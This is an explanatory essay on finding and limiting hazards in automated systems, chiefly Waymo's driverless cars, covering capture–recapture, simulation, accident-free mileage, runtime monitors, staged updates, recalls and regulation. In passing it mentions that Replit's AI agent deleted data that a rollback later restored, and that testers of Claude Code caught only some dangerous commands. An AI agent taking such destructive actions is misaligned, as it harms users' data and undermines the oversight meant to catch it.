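Two teams can use the same methods and produce different lists of hazards. *Measuring Hazard Identification* (Caseley, Guerra and Froome, 2006) studied two contractors competing to supply equipment for a British military vehicle. Both had experienced safety engineers and used HAZOP, checklists and knowledge of similar projects. They recorded 344 and 350 hours of work on three related safety tasks.

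Halfway through the assessment, one contractor had listed 45 hazards and the other 33, but only 22 were on both lists. Excessive vibration was on only one list, and inadequate ventilation was only on the other.

Caseley and colleagues estimated how many hazards both had missed by using capture–recapture, a method biologists use to count animals. They catch some animals, mark and release them, and see how many marked ones turn up in a second catch. If the teams find $N_1$ and $N_2$ hazards, with $N_{12}$ in common, the estimated total is

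$$N = \frac{N_1 N_2}{N_{12}}.$$

The second contractor found 22 of the 45 hazards that the first had found, or 49%. If it found the same share of all the hazards, there were about 67 in total.

| Stage | First contractor | Second contractor | Shared | Found by either | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Midpoint | 45 | 33 | 22 | 56 | 67.5 |
| End | 40 | 41 | 35 | 46 | 46.9 |

The estimate implies that, by the end, the two teams together had missed only about one hazard. But it assumes that the teams worked independently and that every hazard was equally easy to find. Similar engineers with similar checklists tend to find the same hazards and miss the same ones. If there had been ten more hazards that neither team's methods could reveal, neither list would have changed, and the estimate would still have been 46.9.

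The length of a hazard list also depends on its wording. One contractor listed a stressful working environment, inadequate training and inadequate technical manuals, where the other wrote "human error". The contractors gave the same severity to 23 of the 35 hazards they shared at the end. For two others, one contractor's rating was "negligible" and the other's was "catastrophic". Differences in design explained many of the disagreements, such as one contractor's use of more toxic materials.

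Accident records provide a more direct test of hazard analysis. Caseley and colleagues describe earlier research by Suokas in which HAZOP identified 71% of the hazards that appeared in accident reports. In one of Suokas's cases, the most experienced analyst found the fewest hazards. This test still leaves out hazards that haven't yet caused an accident.

### Known and unknown scenarios

ISO 21448, the standard for hazards that arise without a malfunction, is based on the assumption that developers won't know every scenario. It divides scenarios into four groups. The examples here are for the van.

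| | Safe | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | The van follows a bus along a clear road | Low sun blinds the camera, and the engineers know it |
| Unknown | The van meets a street parade that nobody considered, and waits correctly | Mirrored cladding on a new building interferes with the camera and radar, and nobody has noticed |

Developers can reduce the known hazardous group by improving the design or narrowing the operational design domain. To reduce the unknown hazardous group, they first have to find its scenarios through analysis, simulation and road tests, then treat each one as a known hazard. Under the standard, developers need evidence that the remaining risk from both groups is acceptable, but nobody can directly count the scenarios in the unknown group.

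A familiar scenario can also lead to an accident in a new way. Before the San Francisco blackout, an engineer could have classed dark traffic signals as a known scenario without considering that hundreds of cars might send requests at once.

### York's eight stages

The University of York's guidance, which Hawkins and colleagues first issued in 2022, sets out how to search for hazards and show that a system is safe enough. Version 1.1, from July 2026, mainly revises the last of its eight stages.

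| Stage | Developer's task | Example for the van |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Operating context | Define the tasks, conditions and expected scenarios | Deliver parcels in dry weather on certain streets |
| 2. Hazardous scenarios | Analyse the system's decisions in those scenarios | Entering a roundabout when a cyclist is on it |
| 3. Safe operating concept | State how the system must behave | Give way to cyclists |
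| 4. Safety requirements | Turn this into requirements for each part | Detect a cyclist at a stated distance |
| 5. Design | Justify the design choices | Explain the choice of camera and radar |
| 6. Hazardous failures | Look for dangers that the design introduces | The chosen camera works badly in low sun |
| 7. Operation outside the context | Plan for leaving the intended conditions | Stop somewhere safe when it starts to rain |
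| 8. Verification | Show that the system meets its requirements | Test with cyclists on a track |

Developers repeat stages as they learn more. For example, if they find a problem with the camera in stage 6, they may go back and change the operating context.

In the second stage, engineers compare the real situation with the software's model of it, and consider each decision the software could make. If the software detects a cyclist on the roundabout when there isn't one, the van may stop unexpectedly and a car may hit it from behind. The software can also make a bad decision when its model is correct. In one of the guidance's examples, an automatic insulin pump detects that a patient's blood sugar has risen but doesn't change the dose. Osborne and colleagues had proposed a similar process called Decision Safety Analysis.

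The number of combinations grows quickly. With five yes-or-no facts about a junction, there are 32 possible situations and 32 possible sets of beliefs. If the van has four options, that makes 32 × 32 × 4 = 4,096 cases. Some are impossible or harmless, but engineers still have to decide which of the rest deserve attention. They also have to choose the right facts. The guidance mentions a robot whose designers need to record what doors are made of, because some sensors can't detect a transparent one.

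At this stage, it is useful to follow York's older advice and begin the analysis without operators who are there only for safety. Alexander and colleagues recommended in 2009 that engineers assign jobs to people only when there is a clear need. If an assistant's only job is to confirm that the van may cross a dark junction, engineers would first work out what the van would do without her and how dangerous that would be. They would then add her to the analysis, along with the delays and wrong answers she might introduce. This makes it easier to judge whether her confirmation is worth having.

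In the 2026 guidance, Hawkins and colleagues accept that nobody can list every scenario on a city street, and that engineers can analyse conditions outside the intended domain only if they can imagine them. The guidance focuses on individual systems before deployment and doesn't explicitly cover the risks of several systems working together.

### Searching in simulation

Simulators let developers test situations that are too rare or dangerous to stage on a road. Hawkins and colleagues add that developers can begin testing before the complete system exists and can connect real components, such as a camera, to the simulation.

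Developers can also automate the search. A program might vary the speed and timing of a car that cuts in front of the van, keep the versions that come closest to a collision and vary those again. This finds weaknesses quickly, but it doesn't show how often they would matter in normal traffic.

To estimate that, developers can give each simulated crash a weight. Suppose ordinary traffic produces situation $x$ with probability $p(x)$, while the search produces it with probability $q(x)$. After $n$ runs, the estimated chance of a crash is

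$$\hat{P} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} c_i\,\frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)},$$

where $c_i$ is 1 if run $i$ ends in a crash and 0 otherwise. If real drivers make a certain sudden lane change once in 10,000 encounters and simulated drivers make it once in 10, each resulting crash counts as one-thousandth of a crash.

In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (2023), a team led from the University of Michigan trained simulated drivers to make dangerous manoeuvres when these would reveal most about a car's safety. The researchers removed uneventful moments from the training data so that the software learned mainly from situations where a crash was possible. They then tested a real automated car on highway and urban tracks, surrounded by simulated traffic. They reported that their method evaluated the car's safety 1,000 to 100,000 times faster than testing with ordinary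 traffic behaviour.

A gain of that size makes it practical to study dangers that the simulator can represent. It doesn't help with interactions that the builders left out, because the search can never produce them. If a simulated assistant always answers within five seconds, the search won't reveal a backlog. If every simulated wall reflects radar in the usual way, the mirrored building won't cause trouble in the simulation.

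A simulation can reveal an accident that its builders did not foresee, provided it contains all the parts needed to produce it. For example, they might model a dozen vans and the warnings they exchange without realising that one van braking hard could make all of them brake. Running the simulation could show this happening.

Alexander and colleagues warned in 2009 that no simulation is guaranteed to match reality, and that attractive graphics can make a poor model look convincing. Formal verification uses mathematics to prove that a model always has some property, but the model may leave out something important about the van or the street. Hawkins and colleagues therefore recommend combining formal verification with testing.

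### What accident-free miles can show

Road tests include interactions that nobody modelled, but the dangerous ones may take a very long time to appear. Suppose each trial has the same independent probability $p$ of causing harm. The chance of no harm in $n$ trials is $(1-p)^n$. The highest value of $p$ that would still give at least a 5% chance of such a clean record is approximately

$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

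If a van completes 3,000 trips without an accident, the data are still compatible with a risk as high as about one accident per 1,000 trips, which is the upper 95% confidence bound.

Kalra and Paddock applied this to road deaths in *Driving to Safety* (2016), a report from the research institute RAND. Using an American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, they calculated that a fleet would need to drive about 275 million miles without a death to support the claim that driverless cars are no deadlier than cars with human drivers. Driving that far would take 100 cars 12.5 years, running day and night at 25 mph.

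Larger fleets have made this target much more realistic. Waymo's reported driverless mileage grew by about 50 million miles between March and June 2026. At that pace, a fleet would cover 275 million miles in a little over 16 months. But one death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles, and two to about 578 million.

The calculation also assumes that the risk is the same in every mile, but a software update can change it. Developers can argue on engineering grounds that an update doesn't affect some risks, but the mileage can't prove it. A fleet that changes its braking software every month may never accumulate 275 million miles with one version.

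Moving to a new city causes similar problems. Alexander, Ashmore and Banks (2018), in *The State of Solutions for Autonomous Systems Safety*, distinguish three ways real conditions can differ from the data developers used. The inputs may change, for instance if the new city has more fog. How often each answer is correct may change, for instance if more of the buses that stop ahead are school buses. Or the correct answer for the same input may change, for instance if a flashing light that means "give way" in one city means "stop" in another. A good record in the first city is weak evidence of how the system will handle any of these differences.

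In 2018, the three thought statistical methods were very unlikely to provide enough confidence for vehicles, because they require so much data. Waymo's mileage has weakened that objection for common crashes, but more miles don't solve the problem of changing software and conditions.

### How likely is the next incident to be new?

Incident records can also give some idea of how much remains undiscovered. The Good–Turing estimate, named after the mathematicians I. J. Good and Alan Turing, puts the probability that the next incident will be of a new type at

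$$P_{new} \approx \frac{N_1}{N},$$

where $N$ is the number of incidents so far and $N_1$ is the number of types that have occurred exactly once. If a fleet has had 400 incidents and 30 types have occurred once, the estimate is 30/400, or 7.5%. With 20 incidents a month, the developers should expect one or two new types in the next month.

If we remove one of the 400 incidents at random and treat it as the next one, it will be of a new type only when no other incident shares its type. This is true for 30 of the 400.

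The result doesn't mean that 7.5% of all types remain undiscovered. The undiscovered types could be a few fairly common ones or thousands of extremely rare ones. The result also doesn't measure how severe a new incident would be, and it depends on how finely analysts divide incidents into types. If they count hesitating at a cone and hesitating at a barrier as one type, they will probably have fewer types that occurred only once.

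Like the mileage calculation, the estimate assumes that incidents are independent and that their causes stay the same. If one familiar software fault produces another 100 incidents in an afternoon, the estimate falls to 30/500, or 6%, though the developers have learned nothing about undiscovered types. Fixing faults can raise the estimate. If engineers remove every problem the first time it occurs, every later incident will be new and the ratio will approach 100%, even as the vans become safer. The old figure of 7.5% may also be wrong in a new city.

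### Many hazards that are each very rare

In *The Heavy Tail Safety Ceiling* (2018), Koopman argued that finding and fixing problems during road tests may stop improving safety long before a vehicle is safe enough. This happens if much of the remaining risk comes from a "heavy tail", a huge number of hazards that are each extremely rare.

The two invented fleets below have the same overall risk. Each drives 50 million miles, and then engineers perfectly fix every type of dangerous event they have seen.

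| | Fleet A | Fleet B |
|---|---|---|
| Types of dangerous event | 10 | 100,000 |
| Frequency of each type | Once per 10 million miles | Once per 100 billion miles |
| Frequency of all types together | Once per million miles | Once per million miles |
| Expected events in the test | 50 | 50 |
| Types the engineers discover | Probably all 10 | About 50 |
| Expected reduction in risk after the fixes | Over 99% | About 0.05% |

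Fleet B's engineers make five times as many fixes as fleet A's but achieve almost nothing. They couldn't have known this from the number of incidents alone. They could have learned it from the Good–Turing estimate, which would be high because nearly all of their 50 incidents would be of different types. For fleet A, the estimate would probably be close to zero.

The calculation may overstate fleet B's problem because it assumes that every type needs its own fix. One fix can work for thousands of rare events. For example, a van that slows down whenever its camera and radar readings conflict could avoid many accidents without identifying what is in the road. This works only if the van detects that something is wrong, so Koopman's argument is strongest for situations that the software misinterprets with high confidence.

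Real fleets presumably lie between A and B. Developers can look for signs of a heavy tail in their incident records, but only if the records include near misses, and a driverless van may have nobody aboard to report them.

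## Limiting harm from accidents that were not foreseen

If many rare hazards remain undetected after a search, designers need protections that don't depend on knowing an accident's cause. A household fuse, for example, cuts the current whether a drill or a mouse damaged the cable. But whoever fitted the fuse had to know that too much current is dangerous, so protections like this deal with unforeseen causes much better than with unforeseen kinds of harm.

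### Independent limits

Lui Sha's *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001) describes a design called Simplex. Like the van with a main channel and a safety channel, it pairs a complex controller with a simple one. Engineers can prove that the simple controller keeps the machine safe from any starting point within a certain region. A run-time monitor switches to the simple controller when the machine reaches that region's boundary. Sha's examples included the Boeing 777, whose new flight-control software had a backup based on the control laws of the older 747.

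The boundary has to leave the simple controller enough room to act. Suppose a van is driving towards a closed gate at speed $v$, and the simple controller can only brake, at a rate $a$. If the monitor checks the distance $d$ every $\Delta$ seconds, and the van holds its speed between checks, the monitor must switch as soon as

$$d - v\Delta < \frac{v^2}{2a}.$$

At 20 m/s, with braking at 6 m/s² and ten checks a second, the monitor switches about 35 m from the gate if the complex controller hasn't braked, whatever the reason.

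Aviation has a standard for such designs, ASTM F3269, which the standards body ASTM International first published in 2017 for drones and later widened to other aircraft. It allows engineers to use a complex function that they couldn't approve by the usual methods, if they develop the monitor, the switch and the recovery function rigorously enough for the danger involved.

Some of the best evidence comes from the F-16 fighter's automatic ground collision avoidance system, which can override the pilot. It compares the aircraft's predicted path with a stored terrain map. Just before a crash becomes unavoidable, it rolls the aircraft upright, climbs and then returns control to the pilot. It does not need to detect whether the pilot has fainted, become disoriented or looked away. In 2016, it saved a student over Arizona who had lost consciousness in a hard turn. Lockheed Martin, which helped develop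 the system, credits it with saving more than ten pilots.

If the boundary is wrong, the monitor can give false confidence. On a wet road that halves the van's braking, the van needs 67 m to stop, but the monitor still intervenes only 35 m from the gate, and the van hits it at about 50 km/h. Setting the boundary for ice, with braking at 1 m/s², would avoid this, but the monitor would then interrupt the van about 200 m from every gate, even on dry roads, and its owner would soon want to loosen the limit. Engineers can instead adjust the boundary to the measured grip, but then the van's safety depends on the measurement.

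A boundary can also leave out the quantity that matters. The van that fills the hospital bay stays within every limit on speed and distance but still blocks the ambulance's doors.

### Pauses

A pause gives people and programs time to respond. In the flash crash of 6 May 2010, American share prices plunged and largely recovered within minutes. *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*, a report by the US market regulators, reconstructs what happened. One trader's program was selling 75,000 futures contracts on a share index, worth about $4.1 billion, while other firms' programs rapidly passed contracts back and forth. At 2:45:28 pm, an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange stopped trading in these futures for five seconds because the next trades could have set off a cascade of further orders.

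During the pause, traders could enter orders but the exchange didn't execute them. Selling pressure eased, buyers returned, and prices began to recover soon after trading resumed. The large selling program carried on until about 2:51 pm, so the pause seems to have helped without removing the cause. This is only one event, and prices might have recovered without the pause.

Other pauses that afternoon made matters worse. Many trading firms' own systems stopped trading when prices moved sharply. This protected each firm but removed buyers from the market for individual shares, and some shares traded for a cent or less. Regulators later introduced automatic pauses for individual shares and funds. On 24 August 2015, these produced nearly 1,300 halts, many of them in funds that hold many different shares. Traders struggled to work out what the funds were worth, partly because some of the shares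 in them had also stopped trading.

A pause is unsafe if the surroundings keep moving or if others depend on the thing that has stopped. Let $p$ be the probability that something is really wrong, $C$ the expected harm if the machine then carries on, and $S$ the expected harm from stopping. The machine should stop when

$$pC > S.$$

Suppose a van's alarm is right one time in 20, $C$ is 100 and $S$ is 1. Stopping is better, because $C/20$ is 5, which is more than $S$. But $S$ can rise when many machines stop together. In the earlier calculation about stranded taxis, 100 cars that stopped on the same evening caused about 5.5 times as many crashes as 100 that stopped on different days. If $S$ is 5.5, it exceeds 5, and each van should keep moving until it finds somewhere better to stop, which a designer won't discover by testing the alarm on one van.

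### Limits on exposure

Restricting where and when machines operate can reduce harm before a permanent fix is ready. In May 2026, Waymo told the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, that its cars might slow but not stop for a flooded lane on faster roads. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), every affected car had already received an interim remedy that restricted the conditions in which it could drive.

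Restrictions can also move the risk elsewhere. Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* (2026) notes that losing freeway access could change a robotaxi's routes and lengthen its trips. The car then spends more time on streets with pedestrians and junctions.

In a staged release, developers install an update on a few machines first. Suppose a flaw causes one dangerous event per 1,000 car-days. If the developers update 3,000 cars at once and need four days to notice the flaw and reverse it, they should expect 12 events. If they update 60 cars and wait two weeks, they should expect fewer than one. However, there is a 43% chance that no event will occur in those two weeks, in which case the flaw will reach the whole fleet.

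Changing every system at once can be dangerous. In July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to Windows computers around the world. It withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but Microsoft estimated that the update had already affected 8.5 million machines. CrowdStrike then introduced staged releases for updates of that type.

Releasing software in stages limits the damage from a bad update, but the early stages can miss a flaw, and staging a fix delays its benefit. Waymo's school-bus recall illustrates both weaknesses. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the flawed software dated from 20 August 2025 and reached the fleet broadly in mid-September. The first known incident came on 22 September, so the earlier stage apparently hadn't revealed the problem. Waymo also released the fix in stages, between 5 and 17 November. The last of 12 related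 traffic citations was for an incident on 14 November, during the rollout.

Diversity between machines is meant to stop one flaw from disabling them all. A fleet might run two independently written programs, so that a flaw in one leaves the other half of the fleet working. But programmers tend to make similar mistakes. In a 1986 experiment, John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 versions of a program written separately from the same specification and ran a million tests on them. Different versions failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their errors had been independent.

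Waymo has two generations of its driving system on the road, but AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* (2026) reports that both November 2026 recalls covered both generations, a total of 4,488 cars. Building systems different enough not to share such problems would probably require different development teams and data, and engineers would then have to make every safety fix twice.

### Recovery capacity

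When prevention fails, the harm depends on how quickly people and machines can restore a safe state. Companies need to plan enough capacity to do this in the worst hour, since they use little of it in an average one. During the San Francisco blackout, remote agents who could handle ordinary demand fell behind.

The same applies to people who move disabled vehicles. If $M$ cars are stuck and each takes $s$ minutes to clear, clearing them all within $T$ minutes requires

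$$c = \frac{Ms}{T}$$

crews. For 100 cars at 15 minutes each, clearing the roads in half an hour takes 50 crews, even if travel time is zero. Few companies would keep that many waiting. But if 80 of the cars can leave the traffic lane by themselves, ten crews are enough.

Local operation is therefore a large part of recovery capacity. A car that loses its connection should still be able to find a safer place to stop, which the cars in Wuhan apparently couldn't or didn't do. Local operation fails if the fault that cut the connection also damaged the car's own software, so some crews are still needed, though fewer than without it.

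Police and firefighters are often there first, so they can act as extra crews. They need a way to control the car or reach somebody who can. On 6 November 2026, a Waymo car on Interstate 280 in San Francisco tried to get past patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Freedom Bunker's *Waymo Pulls Robotaxis Off Freeways Nationwide* (2026) reports that several officers had to block it with their vehicles, and that the highway patrol had no communication with Waymo about the incident. A simple override would help, but somebody could misuse it to stop or steal a car.

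Designers can also make the machine prefer actions that it can undo. A rollback restored the data that Replit's agent had deleted. A van that waits in front of a row of cones can still go either way, but if it drives between them at speed, it may not be able to get out for a kilometre. Even a reversible mistake can take a lot of work to undo. After CrowdStrike withdrew its update, technicians had to repair many of the crashed computers one at a time, often by hand.

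### Learning from near misses and recalls

A near miss can reveal how an accident could happen before anyone is hurt. NASA has collected confidential reports of near misses in American aviation since 1976. It analyses them and alerts the industry to recurring problems. Pilots have an incentive to report because doing so can protect them from some penalties.

A driverless car has no human at the wheel to report an incident. Its software can record hard braking or a sudden swerve, but it may record nothing unusual if it misclassifies a scene with high confidence and the car drives on. Outside observers help to record incidents that the software misses. Blad (2026), in *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities*, reports that cameras on Austin's school buses recorded Waymo cars illegally passing the buses.

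In a recall, a company must fix a safety defect that it or a regulator has identified, and describe the fix publicly. Waymo usually fixes defects by updating software, so its cars don't have to be taken to a garage. Two series of incidents show how well this process has worked.

| | School buses | Closed freeway lanes |
|---|---|---|
| First incident in the recall filing | 22 September 2025 | 11 April 2026 |
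| Restrictions before the fix | Waymo declined to suspend service near schools | Waymo restricted freeway driving in April and again in May |
| Software fix | 5 to 17 November 2025 | 16 to 29 June 2026 |
| Later incidents | Most of those that NHTSA counted | Eight from 1 October to 6 November, then three on 9 November |
| Response | NHTSA opened a recall query on 6 November 2026 | California ban on 11 November, then a national halt and a second recall |

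### The school buses

Waymo's engineers traced the first series to two functions that each had a sensible purpose but together created a new danger. A long-standing feature kept the cars from holding up buses and other priority vehicles. The August 2025 software changed how the cars predicted other road users' behavior. After that, a car that had correctly stopped for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was blocking the bus and drove on to get out of its way.

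Waymo learned quickly in some respects. Its monitoring identified the first incident even though the police had issued no citation, and the fix reached every affected car within eight weeks. The flaw caused no collisions.

But incidents continued. CBS News' *Waymo recalls more than 3,000 vehicles over faulty software* reports that Austin's school district had recorded a 20th incident by 5 December, with a citation issued after Waymo said it had fixed the problem. The district had counted 23 by late January. The NTSB is investigating one on 14 January involving a bus on a special-needs route, and the one two days earlier in which a remote agent gave the wrong answer. The software fix removed one cause of these incidents but could not have corrected that agent's mistake, which was a separate cause.

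Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) describes NHTSA's new query, which covers 2,895 cars. The regulator found that most of the incidents it identified happened after Waymo finished installing the fix, and will assess whether the fix was adequate. Waymo replied that it had made "significant improvements" around school buses and had received no citations since March 2026.

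Neither statement settles the question. The flawed software was widely used for about two months, and the period after the fix is much longer. Suppose there were 12 incidents in the first two months and 15 in the next ten. Most would have come after the fix, even though the monthly rate fell from 6 to 1.5. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) notes that NHTSA has kept the total confidential, so outsiders can't calculate the actual rates. Waymo's claim is encouraging, but the first incident showed that a car can pass a bus without anyone issuing a citation. Schools also close for the summer.

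The public counts have also caused confusion. Wilson (2026), in *Waymo under NHTSA recall query for school bus*, says that 19 violations in Austin came after the update. But Topka (2025) mentioned all 19 in an NHTSA email, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, only a week after the rollout ended, and Waymo had dated 12 citations to before 15 November. Most of Austin's first 23 incidents therefore seem to come from before or during the rollout, so NHTSA's majority must include incidents that aren't in Austin's early count.

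Waymo could have reduced the danger without finding every cause by keeping its cars away from school buses at the start and end of the school day, as Austin's school district asked. According to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025), Waymo refused because it believed its software fixes were sufficient. Later incidents make that decision look wrong, at least for the first months after the update.

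### The closed freeway lanes

In the second series, Waymo did restrict its cars. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists six incidents in Phoenix in April in which cars drove past ramp-closure signs into planned roadworks. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it improved how its cars learned of closures and responded to them. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes under construction, and Waymo restricted freeway driving again.

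According to the filing, some cars in the May incidents failed to recognise the roadworks, gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway, or both. As with the school buses, the software could let one reasonable goal override another. The update improved recognition, changed the priorities and made cars slow down when they detected possible roadworks. Waymo also made remote agents better able to help a car that entered a closed area.

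Waymo told NHTSA that it began to resume freeway operations on 25 June. *What California regulators want from Waymo* (Nusca, 2026) reports that freeway rides gradually returned in late July, so the June date may refer to driving without passengers.

Cars entered closed freeway lanes eight more times between 1 October and 6 November, according to AutoSpies. *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (Kelety, 2026) reports that three cars entered roadworks near Burlingame, south of San Francisco, on 5 November, and these are probably included in that count. Waymo tightened its operating limits on 6 November. Three days later, another three cars entered closed freeway lanes.

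The new limits still allowed some cars onto freeways where they could encounter a closure. To set a partial limit, engineers have to predict which conditions will trigger the flaw, and their prediction can be as incomplete as their hazard analysis. A ban on all freeway driving doesn't require this prediction, so it is a better temporary measure when earlier fixes have failed.

The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that Waymo filed a second closed-lane recall on 19 November and was still working on the remedy. Waymo attributes the incidents to unusual circumstances and says they caused no injuries or collisions. The company calls its November recalls "standard steps" in improving its technology, according to Engadget's *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes*.

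That is partly fair, since a recall without an injury is how learning in service ought to work. But people may be working in a closed lane, and 24 known entries from April to November are a lot of near misses. The recalls corrected the mechanisms that engineers had found, but the cars kept entering closed lanes for other reasons.

Correcting a fault can take months even after a collision, as the other November recall shows. On 8 May, a Waymo car stopped when an officer directing traffic signalled to it. Passing vehicles then hid the officer, the junction looked clear, and the car moved forward and collided with another vehicle. Waymo finished installing the correction on 6 November, six months later.

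Wilson reports Waymo's argument that recall procedures are poorly suited to continuously updated software. The company has a point about speed, since it finished the school-bus update before filing the recall. But the public learned the cause of those incidents from the filing, and NHTSA's follow-up query gives Waymo a reason to measure whether the update worked.

### Rules that don't wait for a cause

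California adopted rules in April 2026 that allow its Department of Motor Vehicles to restrict part of a driverless service without withdrawing the whole permit. The department used this power on 11 November, when it barred Waymo from operating or testing driverless cars on the state's freeways, calling the cars an "imminent hazard". According to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*, the order will last until Waymo shows that its cars can detect and respond to roadworks, emergency vehicles and other situations. Waymo then halted driverless freeway trips in its other markets.

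China's approach begins before deployment. The Chinese news site 凤凰网科技 describes a draft national standard, completed in June 2026, that would require a vehicle to control itself sensibly, without relying on a remote person, when communication is unstable or remote assistance fails. This would address the apparent weakness in Wuhan whether a software fault, a power cut or a severed cable breaks the connection.

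The government announced the final rules on 4 August, and they take effect on 1 July 2027. AFP's *China draws up safety rules for autonomous vehicles* lists several requirements, including safety equal to a human driver's and a way to deactivate the system. It doesn't mention the communication clause, so the final wording may differ from the draft.

| Rule | When it takes effect | What the company must do | Does anyone need to know the cause? |
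|---|---|---|---|
| Federal recall | After somebody identifies a defect | Correct the defect | Usually, to design the remedy |
| California's freeway order | After repeated dangerous incidents | Keep driverless cars off freeways until it can show an effective correction | Not to impose the order, though probably to lift it |
| China's draft communication clause | Before the vehicle enters service under the standard | Make the vehicle behave safely without remote help | No |

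Of the three, only California's order immediately removes the exposure, but it came after many incidents. The Chinese clause could prevent the first incident if regulators test it realistically. A car that handles a lost connection on an empty test track may still stop in a traffic lane when a hundred other cars lose their connections at the same time.

China is also considering financial incentives. Global Times' *Chinese lawmakers review amendments to Road Traffic Safety Law* describes a draft under which the manufacturer or importer would have to deal with traffic violations committed in self-driving mode, and all autonomous vehicles would need liability insurance. These requirements would give companies a reason to prevent accidents that no technical rule covers, although a fine for passing a school bus may be too small to change their behavior much.

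Not all recent decisions are stricter. Land Line's *California to Waymo* (2026) reports that US regulators have allowed driverless trucks to use warning beacons on the cab when they stop on a highway shoulder. Truck drivers normally get out and place warning devices on the road, which a driverless truck can't do. The beacons replace a recovery task that required a person, but safety groups object that the exemption relaxes the standard.

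### Bringing people back

Another option is to restore some human involvement. Its effect depends on whether the person can only make the machine more cautious or can also override its caution. In Austin, the car had already stopped, and the remote agent's answer allowed it to proceed.

Suppose a fleet meets 10,000 stopped school buses. The software wrongly decides to pass 5 of them and is unsure about another 100, of which 70 have their signals on. The table assumes that an attentive agent answers wrongly 1% of the time. For an inattentive agent, it uses the result from the paid testers of Claude Code, who caught 13.6% of dangerous commands.

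| Arrangement | Buses passed illegally | Questions for agents |
|---|---|---|
| The car waits whenever it is unsure | 5 | 0 |
| An agent can release a car that is unsure | 5.7 | 100 |
| An attentive agent must approve every departure | 0.05 | 10,000 |
| An inattentive agent must approve every departure | 4.3 | 10,000 |

Letting agents release cars shortens delays but adds violations. Requiring approval every time nearly eliminates violations if agents stay attentive, but they probably won't if they have to answer 10,000 questions, nearly all about cars that are right to go. At ten seconds per answer, the cars would also wait a total of about 28 hours. Waymo says its cars meet thousands of school buses a week, so this would be a regular burden. In a blackout, the same requirement could recreate the backlog.

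The first arrangement is the safest that involves no agents, and an uncertain car rarely waits long for a bus. The arrangement is less suitable at a dark junction, where a waiting car may block an ambulance.

A person aboard can do more. In CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*, passenger Elliot Slade describes the signs, lights and police he saw as his taxi sped through roadworks in May. He recognised a danger that the software had missed or given too little weight, but he wasn't responsible for driving. Waymo is now testing on freeways with specialists behind the wheel who can intervene in situations like his.

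Doing this permanently would be expensive. Two shifts a day in each of the 4,488 recalled cars would take nearly 9,000 people, not counting cover for holidays or sick leave. Specialists who rarely had to act would also become less attentive. Going back to ordinary human driving would be worse still if Waymo's safety record is even roughly accurate. A Los Angeles Times analysis in *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) found that Waymo's crash rate per mile is falling.

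The case for putting a specialist aboard is strongest when the measure is temporary and limited to roads where the software has repeatedly failed. Signs and cones usually appear well before a closure's work area, so an attentive specialist has more time to react than when a pedestrian steps out. The specialist should be free to brake or leave the freeway without first working out what has gone wrong. Waymo would also have to record each intervention as a near miss, because unrecorded interventions would hide the flaw until the cars ran without specialists again.
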